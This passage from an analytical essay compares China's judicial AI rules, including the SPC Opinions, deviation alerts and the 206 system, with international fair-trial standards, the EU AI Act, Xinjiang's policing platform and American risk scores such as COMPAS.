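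Under the Covenant, both sides must have the same procedural rights, including the chance to contest each other's evidence, a principle known as equality of arms. Satterthwaite would let prosecutors seek a conviction based on AI evidence only if they are confident that it is rigorously tested and not discriminatory, and that the defence can challenge it after disclosure. These demanding conditions would not cover one of the most influential uses of 206, in which a prosecutor shows a suspect a predicted sentence during plea talks, because the prediction isn't evidence.

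The EU AI Act comes closer to covering that situation. It requires users of many high-risk systems to tell people when the system helps make a decision about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them.

A right to a remedy is of little use without disclosure. The Covenant lets anyone convicted of a crime have a higher court review the conviction and sentence, and Chinese defendants can appeal too. But someone who doesn't know that software suggested the sentence can hardly challenge that on appeal. The Framework Convention has articles on remedies, and each party must set up an independent oversight mechanism, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). In Article 7 of its Opinions, the SPC calls for ways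 to investigate who is responsible when judicial AI causes ethical harm, but it does not give the injured person a right to start an investigation.

Newer SPC opinions, released on 7 September 2026, do not fill this gap because they tell courts how to decide disputes about AI, not how to use AI in judging. Their full title, as translated in Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, refers to "Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence", though the headline of Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) could suggest rules for AI that judges. The opinions cover deepfakes, cloned voices, privacy, self-driving car crashes and the liability of companies that offer generative AI. Shoppers can now rely on them to sue a business whose algorithm unreasonably charged them more, but Yicai Global describes no comparable claim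 for defendants whom a court's algorithm treated worse than others.

### Who watches the judge

The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, treats the right to an independent and impartial tribunal as absolute. States must protect judges from political influence, and UN principles also rule out indirect pressure and interference "from any quarter". In China, by contrast, Party leadership is part of the courts' structure.

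The Opinions reflect this by letting court leaders use AI results, including deviation alerts, to supervise judges. Article 7 also requires developers to build "core socialist values" into judicial AI from the start, and judges have no say over those values, although they can reject individual suggestions.

The UN Secretary-General has warned that judges may face reprisals for departing from a program's recommendation, and that administrators may use court software to impose efficiency targets. Satterthwaite repeats both warnings as general risks. On China, she writes that AI tools monitor judges' decisions and reward conformity, which may increase political oversight. She cites a 2021 article by Stern and colleagues, which predates the Opinions and the language models, but Luo's more recent fieldwork supports the same concern.

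An earlier UNESCO toolkit, from 2023, describes how judges who trust an AI system too much may stop explaining their decisions and instead explain why they didn't follow the system. This risk is also a reason not to make judges justify each departure from earlier cases, even in a public judgment.

Satterthwaite's main remedy is to let judges choose their own tools. In many countries, this would limit the influence of ministers and vendors. It would change less in China, because courts there already commission much of their own software. Judicial control protects independence only if the judiciary's leaders are independent, and the SPC's president is also its Party secretary.

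| Point | SPC's 2022 Opinions | A stricter or comparable international rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Judges, however good AI becomes | UN report: a human judge |
| Telling the parties | No duty | EU AI Act: tell people when many high-risk systems help decide about them |
| Defence access | No right | UN report: the defence must be able to challenge AI evidence |
| Independence | Leaders may use AI results to supervise judges | Covenant: an absolute right to an independent tribunal |
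| Remedy | No new right for the parties | Covenant: review by a higher court |
| Binding force | Policy guidance that parties can't enforce | Covenant: binding on states that ratified it |

### Detention without a judge

Some of the harshest state uses of AI do not involve a court. In Xinjiang, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people as suspicious based on their personal data and behaviour. The Blavatnik School of Government lists examples such as using a VPN, having too many children and keeping an unusual amount of fuel in a car. Police receive the alerts directly and use them as grounds for detention. The "assist only" rule does not protect people here, because it applies to judges and no judge has to be involved.

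Satterthwaite recommends that states never use predictive analytics as a basis for prosecution or detention. The EU AI Act more narrowly bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, and the recent delay left this ban in force. But the Act does not cover systems used only for national security, and a government could describe a platform like Xinjiang's as one of these.

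### What China proposes to other countries

China has published several proposals for governing AI worldwide, starting with the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and followed by plans for training and cooperation. Xinhua reported that on 16 July 2026 twenty-nine founding members signed the agreement that sets up a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and that China issued an action plan on AI ethics around the same time.

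In a speech in Shanghai the next day, Xi Jinping called for open innovation, controls on risk, respect for different civilisations and a central role for the United Nations. He said AI should be a tool that people can trust, and opposed countries putting their own security above that of others. Xinhua's account of the speech and the accompanying documents doesn't mention courts or policing. It reports no rule about software that helps to imprison people, though an ethics plan would be a natural place for one.

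The 2023 initiative asks countries that supply AI abroad to respect the buyer's sovereignty and obey its laws. This would stop a supplier from using its product to interfere in another country. But if the buyer's law lets a court president question judges about their rulings, a supplier could provide the alerts and still comply fully. By contrast, CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises a report in which the UN human rights office applies human rights duties to states when they buy or sell AI as well as when they use it. On that view, a seller's government can't leave it entirely to the buyer to decide whether a system respects human rights.

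### Does Chinese practice weaken global norms?

The argument that China's smart courts weaken fair-trial standards elsewhere has four steps:

1. China promotes its way of using AI in courts.
2. Other countries adopt it.
3. Adoption makes the practice seem normal.
4. Protections for defendants and judges then erode.

Each step can be plausible while the conclusion is unlikely. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the chance of all four would be:

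0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

There is good evidence that China is promoting its judicial AI tools together with the rule that they may only assist judges. The SPC's goals for 2030 include a judicial AI system that leads in making rules and serves as a demonstration, although the intended audience may be mainly Chinese. The SPC also shows its technology to foreign visitors. At the Shanghai seminar, the president of one of the city's intermediate courts described real-time alerts as support for judges and said that AI must never replace them.

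No foreign court is publicly known to have bought Chinese software for deciding cases or supervising judges, though a country could copy the idea without buying the software.

Even wide adoption would not by itself change the law. A state that has ratified the Covenant remains bound by it when other states ignore it. Customary international law can change through practice, but only if states also believe that the law allows what they are doing. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that breaks a rule but claims an exception tends to confirm the rule. Chinese officials go further and say they are following the rule that judges decide cases, so they can hardly be weakening it.

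Expectations could change more easily than law, because many courts have no rules on AI yet. In a 2023 UNESCO survey, up to 44% of judges and other justice workers had used AI for work, while only 9% of respondents said their organisation had issued guidelines. A government that wants a ready-made rule might settle for a short one requiring a human to make the final decision. It could then buy almost any tool that Chinese courts use and still comply. If Chinese practice does lower expectations, the most likely way is through a rule like this, based on a principle that nearly everyone accepts.

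The last step, from normality to lost protections, is the hardest to test because courts can lose independence without a Chinese example. Satterthwaite describes Poland's software for assigning judges, which gave one judge 56 cases in a single draw and others few or none. The authorities had not published the source code, and a Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling on the software. The problem arose inside the EU, but a judge there could take it to a court outside the national government's control.

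The most concrete recent setback in protecting people who face court AI also came from Europe. EU lawmakers delayed their own high-risk rules by 16 months, and a minister from Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, presented the new law as a step towards a more competitive Europe. Competition over AI might therefore weaken safeguards even if no country copies China's courts. This concern is separate from the export of Chinese court systems, and it applies to American companies at least as much as to the SPC.

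China's courts reserve decisions to judges more explicitly than the Covenant does, which refutes the claim that China officially favours robot judges. It doesn't answer the complaint about independence and defence rights, because a rule can require a human decision and still let the judge's superior read every alert without showing any to the defence.

### Risk scores in democracies

Some American courts also consult risk scores, which estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime or miss a hearing, when deciding on bail or a sentence. Amnesty International's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Systems* (2025) describes sentencing algorithms as increasingly common across jurisdictions. It would be inconsistent to condemn Shanghai's danger scale but accept an American one merely because a democracy uses it.

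COMPAS, a commercial American tool, is the best-known example. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county with whether they reoffended. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. The developer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

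Both claims can be true if the groups' reoffending rates differ. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 250 of 1,000 in another. A tool labels 500 people in the first group and 250 in the second as high-risk, and 60% of the labels are right in each. The wrong labels then fall on:

first group: 200 of 500 who do not reoffend = 40%

second group: 100 of 750 who do not reoffend = 13%

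People disagree about which kind of equality is fair, but in Florida they could debate this using real scores, which ProPublica obtained through a public records request. Nobody outside the Chinese authorities can do the same for the 206 system.

The difference in secrecy is smaller than critics of China might expect. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider COMPAS even though its formula was a trade secret. The developers of ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire, also kept its source code secret. Satterthwaite reports that American courts have admitted ShotSpotter evidence in 200 criminal cases, sometimes without an admissibility hearing.

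But Loomis knew his score, could dispute the facts behind it and could challenge its use in court, which published its decision. The court ruled that a score must not determine the sentence and that judges must receive a written warning about the tool's limits. A Chinese suspect who hears a predicted sentence from the prosecutor can't check how the system reached it.

The two kinds of tool also put different pressures on judges. A risk score predicts the defendant's behavior, while a deviation alert, such as those the Blavatnik School of Government describes at Jiangsu's high court, is a warning about the judge's own sentence. An American judge who ignores a risk score may fear bad publicity if the defendant commits another crime, and many state judges have to win elections. But when American judges depart from a score, their superiors don't normally receive an automatic warning.

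American risk scores are in one respect harder to defend than a sentencing calculator like Little Judge Bao, because they can add months in prison for something the defendant has not done. The calculator works mainly from what the defendant did and how they behaved afterwards. Satterthwaite's recommendation against detention based on predictive analytics would rule out relying on both American bail scores and Shanghai's danger scale.
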